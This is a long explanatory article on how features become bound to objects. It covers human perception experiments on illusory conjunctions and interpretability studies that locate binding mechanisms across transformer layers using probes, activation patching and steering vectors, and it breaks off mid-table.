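# How concepts become bound across a model's layers, and where to intervene

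## Features, binding, layers and steering

Binding is the task of representing which features belong to the same object, where a feature is a single property that a person or a model represents. A picture of a red square next to a blue circle contains the features red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a blue square next to a red circle contains the same features. A system that kept only a list of the features present could not tell the two pictures apart and would have to guess the colour of the square.

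*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces a simple version of the binding problem to Rosenblatt's work in 1961. If a network represents each object as a pattern of active features, showing it two objects at once merges their patterns into one set, with nothing to link each feature to its object. The paper calls this the "superposition catastrophe". For example, a red square and a blue triangle together activate every feature of a red triangle that isn't there, which *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) calls a "ghost" memory. People make similar mistakes, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions. Machine learning could mostly ignore the problem for years because, as *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) pointed out, many popular image datasets showed only one object at a time.

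Language models can't avoid binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, give the example of a text that mentions a green square and a blue circle. A model can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, but it can't store there which shape is green in a text it has never seen. It has to work that out in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. So binding happens somewhere in the computation, and an experimenter can look for where it happens and try to change it.

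### Inside a transformer

Most of these models are transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, and GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Interpretability researchers mostly describe how a transformer's layers work using the picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a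 score for every possible next token.

A layer consists of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and attention, which copies information from the stream at one position into the stream at another. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In ordinary language models, it only reaches backwards, from a token to the ones before it. In the phrase "a red square", the position of "square" can pick up "red", but not the reverse. In "a square that is red", only the position of "red" can pick up the other word. Any link between the two words therefore has to appear at a particular position, in some particular layer or layers. This is also true of models that take images, though many of their positions belong to image patches.

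Elhage and colleagues also note that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Something written at layer 5 can still be in the stream at layer 25, even if no layer in between used it.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model. Layer 14 of 28 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Conventions vary slightly. For example, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) numbers layers from 0 and divides by the number of the last layer, so layer 20 of a 28-layer model is at 20/27, or 0.74, rather than 20/28, or 0.71.

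### Probes, interchange interventions and steering vectors

To find out what a vector contains, researchers train a probe: a simple classifier that takes in activations and predicts a concept, meaning a human-named property or category such as joy or old age. The usual kind is linear. For an activation vector h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned number, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The simplicity matters. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that if the function doing the reading is itself very complex, its success may reveal only that the input data held the information, and little about the network. And even a good linear probe shows only that the information is present. To show that it does anything, someone has to interfere.

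An interchange intervention is one way to interfere. The experimenter runs the model on an original input and on a second, counterfactual input, copies chosen activations from the second run into the first, lets the computation finish and looks at the output. Many papers call this activation patching. Feng and Steinhardt used passages that put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When they replaced the activations at the first country's token with activations from a passage about a different country, the model's answer about the first person switched to the new country, and its answer about the second person stayed as it was. Researchers often score such a swap as a fraction:

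effect = (patched − original) / (counterfactual − original)

Each term is the same measurement, such as the score of one answer, taken in a different run. A result of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it moved the output fully to the counterfactual.

A steering vector is a blunter tool, and a more convenient one when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. It is a direction that the experimenter adds to the activations during a run to make a concept stronger or weaker in the output. The common recipe takes the average activation over examples that have the concept and subtracts the average over examples that lack it:

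v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

h' = h + a v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes away from the concept.

This toy example uses vectors of two numbers, where a real model's have thousands. Suppose that two joyful sentences give (4, 3) and (6, 5) at some layer, so their mean is (5, 4). Two neutral sentences give (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). Then v = (5, 4) − (2, 2) = (3, 2). If a new neutral sentence has h = (1, 3), adding av moves it to (2.5, 4) when a = 0.5 and to (4, 5) when a = 1. A linear probe with its boundary halfway between the two means would score a vector as 3(h₁ − 3.5) + 2(h₂ − 3), where a positive score means joy. The sentence scores −7.5 before steering, −1 at a = 0.5 and +5.5 at a = 1, where the probe classifies it as joyful. The arithmetic more or less guarantees that classification. Whether the model then *writes* something joyful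 depends on what the remaining layers do with (4, 5), which can't be calculated from this layer alone.

Wang and colleagues added two refinements when they steered emotions in models that handle text, audio and images. They removed from v the two directions along which their examples varied most overall, because a plain difference of means can pick up variation that has little to do with the emotion. They also scaled each push to a fixed share of the length of the vector it was added to (12% in their main experiments), so that pushes at different layers would be comparable.

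A steering vector for "red" doesn't specify *which* object should be red. Adding it at every position pushes both the square and the circle towards red. Recolouring only the square requires either choosing the positions carefully or directly changing the binding between colour and shape.

### Denoising steps

Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many denoising steps. These steps are a second dimension to search, in addition to the layers. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a network to predict random noise mixed into real images. To make a new image, they started from pure noise, had the network estimate the noise in it, subtracted a small part of that estimate, and mixed a little fresh noise back in. They repeated this 1,000 times, leaving out the fresh noise in the last round. Text-to-image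 models also give the network a written prompt. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), the same basic method now underlies the best generators of images, audio and video.

Each denoising step is a complete run through all of the network's layers. Every step reuses the same network, whose layers each have their own weights, and Ho and colleagues supply the step number as an extra input. Within a step, each layer works on what the layers below have computed. Only the partly cleaned-up image, or a compressed version of it, passes from one step to the next, so a vector added at layer 10 can affect the next step only by changing that image. A generator with 30 layers and 50 steps offers 1,500 combinations of layer and step, and the region of the picture is a further choice. Papers often count steps downwards, from the noisiest to the cleanest, so a high number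 means an early step.

Some language models also use diffusion. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes them as starting with a row of masked positions and repeatedly filling some in, not necessarily from left to right. Such a model can settle on its answer before it has filled in the reasoning, even though the reasoning comes first in the text.

### Readable, bound and committed

Papers in this area use "emerges" or "forms" for concepts and "decides" for models, and these words can refer to quite different events.

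A concept becomes readable when a probe can recover it, which rarely happens all at once. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how well activations for and against a concept separate at each layer, for seven concepts in 35 models. The separation built up over stretches of layers and often had more than one peak. Here, "concept formation" means such a stretch, and "the layer where the concept forms" is at best shorthand for it.

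A concept can also be readable at a layer where changing it has little effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how an 80-layer model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Their probes read this best at layer 8, but patching it there had an effect of only 0.01 on a readout at the last layer, on the 0-to-1 scale above, compared with 0.86 at layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the exact layers shouldn't be given much weight, but the gap is large. The reverse can also happen. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that flipped the prediction when patched, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

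Representing a feature is separate from binding it to an object. In "a red square", a probe could presumably read "red" at the token "red" from the first layer, before the model had bound the colour to the square. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer transformers on a task with coloured shapes and looked for where this binding happened. In the models that had trained on images, the early layers held colour and shape at their own tokens. Attention then copied the colour into the shape's token, and probe accuracy for colour jumped there.

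Their text-only model relied on the order of the items. Colour never became clearly readable at the shape's token, yet the model answered every question correctly on lists of up to eight objects, the lengths it had trained on. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar reliance on order as a common finding in language models, which can match the second box to the second fruit by position alone. The absence of a probe signal is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to bind.

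The remaining event is commitment, the point after which a stated intervention no longer changes the output as intended. This point can differ between interventions. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, started image generators on a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched partway to "a realistic photo of an old person". If the switch comes too late, the finished picture shows no sign of age, so the model has committed with respect to prompt changes. A direct edit to the activations at the same step might still work.

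Other authors use the term for something they observe without intervening. Wang and colleagues use it for the layer at which the word for the emotion first enters the model's 50 most likely next tokens, typically layer 23 of 28 in their main model. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when the model's preference among possible answers settles, which happens before the answer appears in the text, even when the answer is wrong. These measurements are useful, but they don't establish that it is too late to change the output.

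Multiple-choice questions provide the clearest evidence that a model can choose an answer and bind it to a letter at separate points. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to identify the winning option at two places in the prompt: just after the last option, and at the "Answer: (" before the model's reply. Then they shuffled the letters A to D while leaving the option texts in their original order. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes still found the position of the winning text but no longer found the right letter. At the answer prefix, in the late layers, they found the right letter but not the position of the text. The model had apparently picked the winning text first and attached a letter to it later, at a different position. Changing the chosen option would therefore require intervening in a different place from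 changing only its letter.

The order of choosing and binding can vary between tasks. In Wong and colleagues' task, the model makes a choice before it binds. But to answer "what colour is the square?", a model presumably has to bind the colour to the square before it can choose a word.

Suppose a model has read about a red square and a blue circle, and someone wants it to answer that the square is green. They could edit the token "red" in an early layer, before attention has copied the colour to other positions. They could instead edit the token "square" in a later layer, or the last position just before the model answers. With an image generator, they would also have to choose a denoising step. Later layers may not use an edit made too early, or may overwrite it, and an edit made too late may come after the output is settled. The practical question is which layer, token position or denoising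 step to change for a given concept, and whether there is a way to find out without trying them all.

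## How binding errors are measured in people

Someone who glimpses a red square and a blue circle may report a blue square. They may have seen both colours and attached the wrong one to the square, which is a binding error, or they may have missed the square's colour and guessed. The report is the same either way, so anyone studying where binding happens, in a brain or a model, first needs a way to tell the two apart. Psychologists have worked on this since the late 1970s.

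### Feature integration theory

Much of their work responds to the theory in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). Treisman and Gelade proposed that the visual system first registers features, such as colours and orientations, automatically and across the whole scene at once. Attention then moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each. Without attention, features can recombine at random, although expectations limit the results. For example, people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, even when they are attending to something else.

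If this is right, finding a single feature should be quick however crowded the scene is, while finding a combination should take longer with every item added. Treisman and Gelade had six people search cards holding 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. In one condition the target was a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested each took about 60 milliseconds to check. The slope was roughly half as steep when the target was present, as expected if people stop once they find it. In the other condition the target was any blue letter or any S. When a target was present, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

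However, in a lecture published as *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman later reported that people find some combinations much faster, such as a very distinct colour with a very distinct size. They may be able to dismiss a whole set of wrong items at once without binding anything. Search times are therefore less direct evidence about binding than errors are.

### Making people misbind

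The theory implies that people should swap features between objects when they can't attend to each object in turn. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, tested this by flashing coloured letters together with two digits. Treisman later described one such display as lasting about 200 milliseconds. People had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention, and then report any coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of trials they reported a letter in another letter's colour, nearly as often as they reported a correct pairing.

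In another of their experiments, described in Prinzmetal's *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (1981), people looked for a target such as a red N in a row of three coloured letters with digits on either side. The experiment compared two kinds of display that lacked the target. Some had a green N and a red X, so swapping colours would produce a red N. Others had a green N and no red at all, so only misperceiving a colour could produce one. People wrongly reported the target in 35% of the first kind and 22% of the second, and correctly reported it in 68% of the displays that contained it. The 22% means that people often reported a red N when there was nothing red to misbind.

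In a third design, people saw four shapes that differed in colour, size, outline and filling, and a marker then showed which one to describe. They also had to report digits. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, found that people attributed features of the other three shapes to the marked shape more often than features absent from the display. This difference disappeared when they no longer had to report the digits.

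Prinzmetal's experiment suggests that some of these errors are perceptions rather than muddled answers. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in briefly shown rows of circles. When one circle held a vertical line and another a horizontal line, people reported a plus that wasn't there on 22% of trials if both circles belonged to the same visual group, and on 15% if they belonged to different groups. The lines were in the same positions in both cases. With two parallel lines, which can't make a plus, the figures were 7% and 5%. Five of the twelve said, unprompted, that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines, which the displays never contained. The grouping effect also shows that features don't recombine entirely at random.

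### Why a raw count misleads

In an experiment by Ward, in *What do feature detectors detect?*, people judged whether the letter P in a three-letter string matched a colour they had just seen. They wrongly said yes on 23% of trials when another letter had that colour, and on 6% when none did. Ward took these errors as a sign of misbinding but warned that they could have other causes. If the colour to match is red, a person might miss the colour of the P, notice some red in the display, and say yes because red is the only colour they noticed, without having swapped the colours of any letters.

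The simplest correction uses errors that can't be swaps. Henderson and McClelland showed people a target letter and a distractor letter in two different colours, out of four possible colours. A person who guesses at random will pick the distractor's colour a quarter of the time and one of the two absent colours half the time. So guessing should produce half as many apparent swaps as absent colours, and the corrected rate is

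binding errors = (answers with the distractor's colour) − 0.5 × (answers with an absent colour)

In their first experiment, people gave the distractor's colour on 7.9% of trials and an absent colour on 5.9%, which leaves about 5% as binding errors.

The correction assumes that people who miss the target's colour guess evenly among all four. Here is an invented example of what happens if they don't. An observer sees a red X and a green O 1,000 times, always identifies the X correctly, and has to name its colour from red, green, blue and yellow. Suppose that they see the X's colour 80% of the time and, independently, the O's colour 50% of the time. When they see both, they pair them correctly 90% of the time. The trials then divide up as follows:

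- They see both colours on 400 trials, and say red on 360 and green on 40. Those 40 are the real binding errors.
- They see only red on 400 trials, and say red.
- They see neither on 100 trials, and guess: 25 red, 25 green and 50 blue or yellow.
- They see only green on the remaining 100 trials, and what they say depends on how they use that knowledge.

| On seeing only green, the observer... | Says green | Names an absent colour | Corrected count |
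|---|---|---|---|
| guesses among all four colours | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| assumes that the X was green | 165 | 50 | 140 |
| rules green out for the X | 65 | 117 | 7 |

The observer binds equally well in every row and makes 40 binding errors each time, but the corrected count ranges from 7 to 140. The last row is plausible, because in one of Henderson and McClelland's experiments the corrected rate was slightly below zero, and they suggest that people had noticed the distractor's colour and excluded it.

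Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues (1996), in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, called the traditional way of detecting illusory conjunctions "fundamentally flawed" and proposed a formal model instead. Later researchers developed this approach into a tree of possibilities much like the list above. It has a probability t of seeing the target's colour, a probability n of seeing the distractor's colour, and a probability α of pairing them correctly. With two objects, α = 1 means perfect binding and α = 0.5 means that the pairing is a coin toss. For the first row of the table, the equations are

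P(absent colour) = (1 − t) × 1/2

P(distractor's colour) = t × n × (1 − α) + (1 − t) × 1/4

The observed rates were 0.10 and 0.09. The first equation gives t = 0.8, and the second then gives n × (1 − α) = 0.05. If n is 0.5, α is 0.9, the value used in the example. But if the observer had seen the distractor's colour every time (n = 1), the same answers would give α = 0.95. Colour reports alone can't separate n from α, so researchers also score shape errors and fit all the probabilities together, which takes a lot of data. Henderson and McClelland kept to the simple subtraction because some of the extra errors were too rare in their experiments to give stable estimates. The tree also assumes a guessing rule, but the assumption is explicit, and researchers can check how well the fitted model reproduces the answers.

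Ashby and colleagues also proposed a different explanation for the errors, in which people register the features correctly but are unsure where each one was. In their two new experiments, a model with this assumption fitted the data better than one derived from feature integration theory. Uncertainty about location would explain why swaps are usually rarer the farther apart the objects are. In *The Function and Fallibility of Feature Integration*, Lins, Schneegans and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made these errors on 12.9% of trials when the two letters were adjacent and 4.4% when another letter stood between them. Lins and colleagues produced a similar decline in a simulation by making the selection of locations imprecise. As in people, the illusory object in their simulation tended to appear about halfway between the two real ones.

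### Does attention do the binding?

Treisman and Schmidt's evidence for attention's role was that swaps disappeared without the digit task. But Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the comparison had also changed how long the display lasted, how uncertain people were about the target's location, and how soon they could report it. Any of these could affect errors. The logic of such tests is also a problem, and a Psychonomic Society commentary, *AP&P Digital Event*, describes it as one-way. Misbinding supports the theory, but if people don't misbind, a defender can say that the digits failed to occupy their attention.

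Henderson and McClelland argue that researchers have mixed up two phenomena. Most studies place the objects close together, so the errors may largely be due to crowding, in which nearby objects make each other harder to perceive whether or not people attend to them. In one study, people kept making such errors even when the display lasted 15 seconds. Swaps between distant objects are harder to produce, but crowding can't cause them, so they test the theory better.

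To study these errors, Henderson and McClelland put the target letter and the distractor letter on opposite sides of the centre of the screen and had people attend to two digits. When the digits were near the centre, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower for a target just inside a digit's position than for one just outside it, and reports of the distractor's colour were 5.1 points higher. Moving the distractor in or out made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that features mix when they lie inside the same attended region, which predicts that these errors require both letters to be between the digits. Henderson and McClelland propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze. On their account, a letter in the shadow is processed poorly, and a colour from elsewhere in the display can replace its own.

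In Henderson and McClelland's second experiment, the digits stayed on the screen but people ignored them, and the swaps disappeared. That supports a role for attention, although Henderson and McClelland acknowledge a concern that the displays were also fainter and about half as long. Memory plays some part too. When a cue after the display told people what to report first, the results correspond to a corrected swap rate of about 7.5% for digits first and 4% for the letter first. Attention clearly affects how often people misbind, but the evidence that it joins the features is weaker, since poor perception of the target could produce the same pattern.

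### When the brain binds, and how

Ro, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) to look for when brain activity differs between correct trials and binding errors. They showed people a coloured triangle and a coloured diamond for 150 milliseconds, then a patterned image to disrupt further processing. People chose the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. In the 18 people analysed, 35% of answers were correct, 23% gave the triangle the diamond's colour, and the rest were other errors.

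Between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the shapes appeared, a signal associated with attention was the same size on correct trials and on binding errors. It was smaller on other errors, as if people had attended to the shapes less well on those trials. Between 300 and 650 milliseconds, a signal associated with visual short-term memory was almost twice as large on correct trials as on binding errors. Ro and colleagues conclude that binding happens between these two stages, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Within that window, they found a significant difference between the two sides of the brain on binding errors but not on correct trials. However, they tested each type of trial separately, which doesn't establish that the difference between the two sides was larger on binding errors than on correct trials.

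Their correction for guessing also makes the result harder to interpret. They fitted a tree model and estimated α at 0.58. If binding either succeeds or leaves the pairing to chance, this means that binding succeeded on 16% of trials and that people had a 50% chance of getting the pairing right on the other 84%. Many of the "correct" trials would then have been lucky guesses, and the comparison would be between two mixtures.

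One family of theories holds that neurons bind features by firing in synchrony. Neurons that represent red and square fire together, while those for blue and circle fire together at other moments. The main objection is that synchrony could label features as belonging together, but doesn't explain how the brain works out which ones to synchronise. Ro and colleagues found no difference in alpha rhythms (8 to 12 cycles per second) between correct trials and binding errors, and took this as evidence against synchrony. But they didn't analyse the faster gamma rhythms, which scalp electrodes measure unreliably, so this is weak evidence against synchrony in general.

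Another proposal is that neurons representing an object's features all fire more strongly while the brain is binding them. This needs no precise timing, but it seems to work for only one object at a time, since boosting red, square, blue and circle together would leave it unclear which color belongs to which shape. The larger memory signal on correct trials fits this proposal, though Ro and colleagues note that it could also reflect differences in attention.

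According to the feedback account, signals first sweep forward through the visual system, and later areas then send information back to early ones to determine which features go together. Ro and colleagues cite experiments in which a patterned image shown after the display increased binding errors, and others in which magnetic pulses disrupted binding when they reached early visual areas between 150 and 240 milliseconds. It is hard to show that such interruptions stop feedback specifically, rather than just damaging perception. Ro and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. They count the late timing of binding in favour of this account, but they count the unchanged alpha rhythms, which some researchers link to feedback, against it. They had no condition without the patterned image, so they couldn't test whether it caused the errors.

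The psychologist Vincent Di Lollo has argued that the binding problem is ill posed because it assumes that the brain represents features such as colour and shape separately and then has to reunite them. Many visual neurons respond to combinations of features from the start. Treisman accepted that this was true of several combinations involving orientation, though colour and motion seemed to follow separate pathways. Di Lollo's objection is a good one against any theory that begins with completely separate features. However, people still make binding errors, and neurons for a few common combinations wouldn't cover every pairing a person can see.

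### What carries over to models

This test design transfers well to models. An experimenter can give a model a red square and a blue circle, ask for the square's colour, and offer red, blue, green and yellow as answers. Answering "blue" may be a binding error, while "green" is another kind of error. The experimenter can then swap the colours in a second input to check that the model isn't answering "red" every time. The same scoring works for vision-language models that describe pictures, and for checking whether a steering vector has changed the colour of the intended object.

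The correction needs more care with models, because a model that doesn't know the answer may favour a common colour word or the one it read last. Each colour should therefore appear equally often as the target's colour, the distractor's colour and an absent option, and each order should be used equally often. Experimenters can measure t and n more directly in models by asking about each colour separately or training a probe for it, although a probe may pick up a colour that the model doesn't use.

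A binding window of 200 to 300 milliseconds in people can't be converted into a relative depth in a model, because a layer doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of brain time and a model has no equivalent of a 150-millisecond glimpse. The mechanism may also differ. If the feedback account is right, the brain binds features by sending signals back to areas that have already processed them, whereas a late layer in a standard transformer can't send a correction back to an early one within the same pass.

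## Finding where a language model links attributes to entities

A language model might read that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then be asked about one of them. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, the model's activations for the passage must already contain whatever it needs to connect Alice with France. An experimenter can look for this information at each token and layer.

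### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt call Alice and Bob entities, and France and Thailand their attributes. They proposed that the model attaches a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Alice and France get tag 0, while Bob and Thailand get tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute that has Bob's tag. On their account, the model simply adds the tag to its representation of the word:

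activation at an entity = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

activation at an attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

Here f is a vector for the word and b is a vector for tag number k. The entity and attribute versions of a tag can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt's first test, factorizability, checks whether a token's activations hold everything that matters about its half of the pair. If so, an experimenter can replace them with activations from another passage. Swapping in a different country changed the answer about only one person. When they also transplanted a new name, the model gave the new country for that name. When asked about the person whose name they had overwritten, it assigned roughly equal probability to each country.

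Second, Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model pairs the first name with the first country just because of their positions in the text. The models in the study account for position through a separate adjustment to each token, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its contents. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people barely changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

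The third test edits the tags themselves. Nobody can observe b(0) or b(1) directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average at the first country. The particular countries average out, which leaves

d = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They then added d to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand":

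f_A(France) + b_A(0) + d = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − d = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

France now has Bob's tag and Thailand has Alice's. If the additive account is right, the model should answer as though the two people had traded countries. This table gives the share of answers that were correct according to the original passage, in a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters:

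| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors instead, in any of these three ways | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The near-zero accuracy means that the model was consistently picking the other country. If it had only lost the link, it would still have been right about half the time, since there were two countries to choose from. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, so the answers depend on whether the tags match, and the edits hadn't simply damaged the model. The random vectors were as long as the real ones, so the size of the edits doesn't explain the result.

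The tags carry over between tasks to some extent. In a task with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones taken from other kinds of text. Tags from the original task gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of binding IDs.

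Whether a model develops binding IDs seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". In networks trained on varied pairings, swapping the IDs flipped the answer every time. The rate fell to 44% when each token always filled the same role in training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A network without attention also reached 100%, so the mechanism isn't unique to transformers. In a related task about abstract patterns, some networks were nearly always right on familiar kinds of data, yet the equivalent edit almost never flipped their answers. Correct answers alone are therefore poor evidence that a model has binding IDs.

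Feng and Steinhardt replaced or shifted a token's activations at every layer at once. Their edits show that the tags are at the country's token and at the person's token together with the one just after it, which they always edited together. But the edits can't show which layer writes a tag or which layer reads it.

### A direction for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited one layer at a time in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Each of their texts lists the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and ends with a phrase like "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that final phrase and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes were arranged along one of these directions in the order the text mentioned them.

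Pushing Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about its contents. In one example, the items were listed in the order coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat. Six pushes of increasing size produced the answers stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The repeated map and the missing coat suggest that the model represents order on a continuous scale, with a range for each box, and that equal steps don't always move Box Z to the next range. Feng and Steinhardt's tags behaved similarly. When they moved two tags close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the model could no longer distinguish them.

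The direction mainly records the order of the boxes and objects, which the model then uses to find the right object. This order is different from both word position and the relation between a box and its contents. Adding filler words at the start of the text shifted every box to a later position but hardly affected where the boxes fell along the direction. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same boxes and objects without saying that any object was in a box, the boxes and objects still lined up in order.

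In their layer sweep, the edit worked at layers 7 to 15 of 32, and best at layer 8. But they made the edit at the letter in the final phrase, where the model has already processed the whole list and is identifying the relevant box. They didn't examine how the model encodes order where the boxes are first mentioned.

Order of appearance alone also can't identify the right attribute when a person has several. Suppose a text says "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", then says that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To find Berlin, a model needs both the person and the relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that the activations at the city names form a rough grid, with the person's number along one axis and the relation's number along the other. Berlin is in the cell for person 2,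 relation 2. When they moved Berlin's activations around this plane, the model's score for Berlin was highest within that cell and fell towards the edges. Larger disturbances within the plane lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbances in random directions had little effect.

The grid also reflects meaning as well as order. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, tended to get similar positions on it. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the grid was clearest at layers 10 to 20 of 32, with a peak around 15. The 2024 study made its edits at layer 10 of the base version of the same model, at the query token. The gap between layers 10 and 15 could come from the different tokens or from the different methods, since the grid was easiest to read around layer 15, while layer 10 was where an edit was effective.

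### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed a binding from the first mention of a character to the answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose that the first uses beer and the second uses coffee. The question asks what one of the characters believes a container holds. (They wanted to know how models track beliefs, but when neither character can see the other, the task is mostly binding.)

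They call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of some reference information, such as "second character". The model puts one copy, the address, next to information it may need later, called the payload. It puts the other copy, the pointer, at a later token where it needs the payload. Attention at that token matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward.

For these stories, the model does two lookups. It first uses the character and the container to determine whether the answer is the first drink or the second. It then uses that position to retrieve the word for that drink.

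Prakash and colleagues used an interchange intervention with three possible outcomes to test whether the activations at the last token held the drink's number or the word itself. In the original story, the correct answer is coffee, the second drink. The counterfactual story has new drinks and lists the characters and containers in the opposite order, so the correct answer is tea, the first drink. They copied the last token's activations from the counterfactual run into the original run. If those activations held the word, the answer would become tea. If they held only a pointer to the first drink, the answer would become beer, which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either question.

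Patching at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching beyond layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56. The "beer" result strongly suggests that the activations at layers 34 to 52 hold a pointer to the word.

They then looked for the addresses in the activations at the drink words. They took the activations at "beer" from a story where beer came second and put them into a story where it came first, and did the reverse with "coffee". The words stayed the same and only the information about order changed. The swap flipped the answer most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

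Prakash and colleagues last searched the tokens for the characters and containers, where the information about order originates. The edit worked there at layers 20 to 34, but only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new order numbers spread to both the pointers and the addresses, which still matched, so the answer stayed the same. Feng and Steinhardt got the same cancellation when they swapped both sets of tags. An ordinary layer sweep at these tokens would have shown little effect, and a researcher could easily have concluded that layers 20 to 34 weren't involved in binding.

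The layer ranges come from 80 stories that the model answered correctly, all built on one template, so the exact boundaries could well differ for other texts.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Feng and Steinhardt's main tests and the lookback stories used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 and found that order stopped being enough. They describe three mechanisms, which the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" can illustrate:

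- The positional mechanism works out that the question is about the fourth group and fetches the food or drink from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism carries the word "Tim" forward and fetches whatever goes with Tim.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to "tea" itself, and uses it to fetch "tea".

The reflexive mechanism lets the model find an entity that comes before its attribute. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" In the original sentence, "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can't record at "Tim" what he loves, but it can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model can retrieve that pointer from the earlier "tea", pass it to the last token, and use it to find "Tim".

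Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so watching the model answer questions can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a second text that would make them disagree. In their example it is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on this text and copied its activations at the last token into the run on the original. The answer then depends on what those activations contain:

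| What the copied activations contain | Where it leads in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position "second group" | Joe's group | jam |
| The word "Ann" | Ann's group | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim's group, as before | tea |

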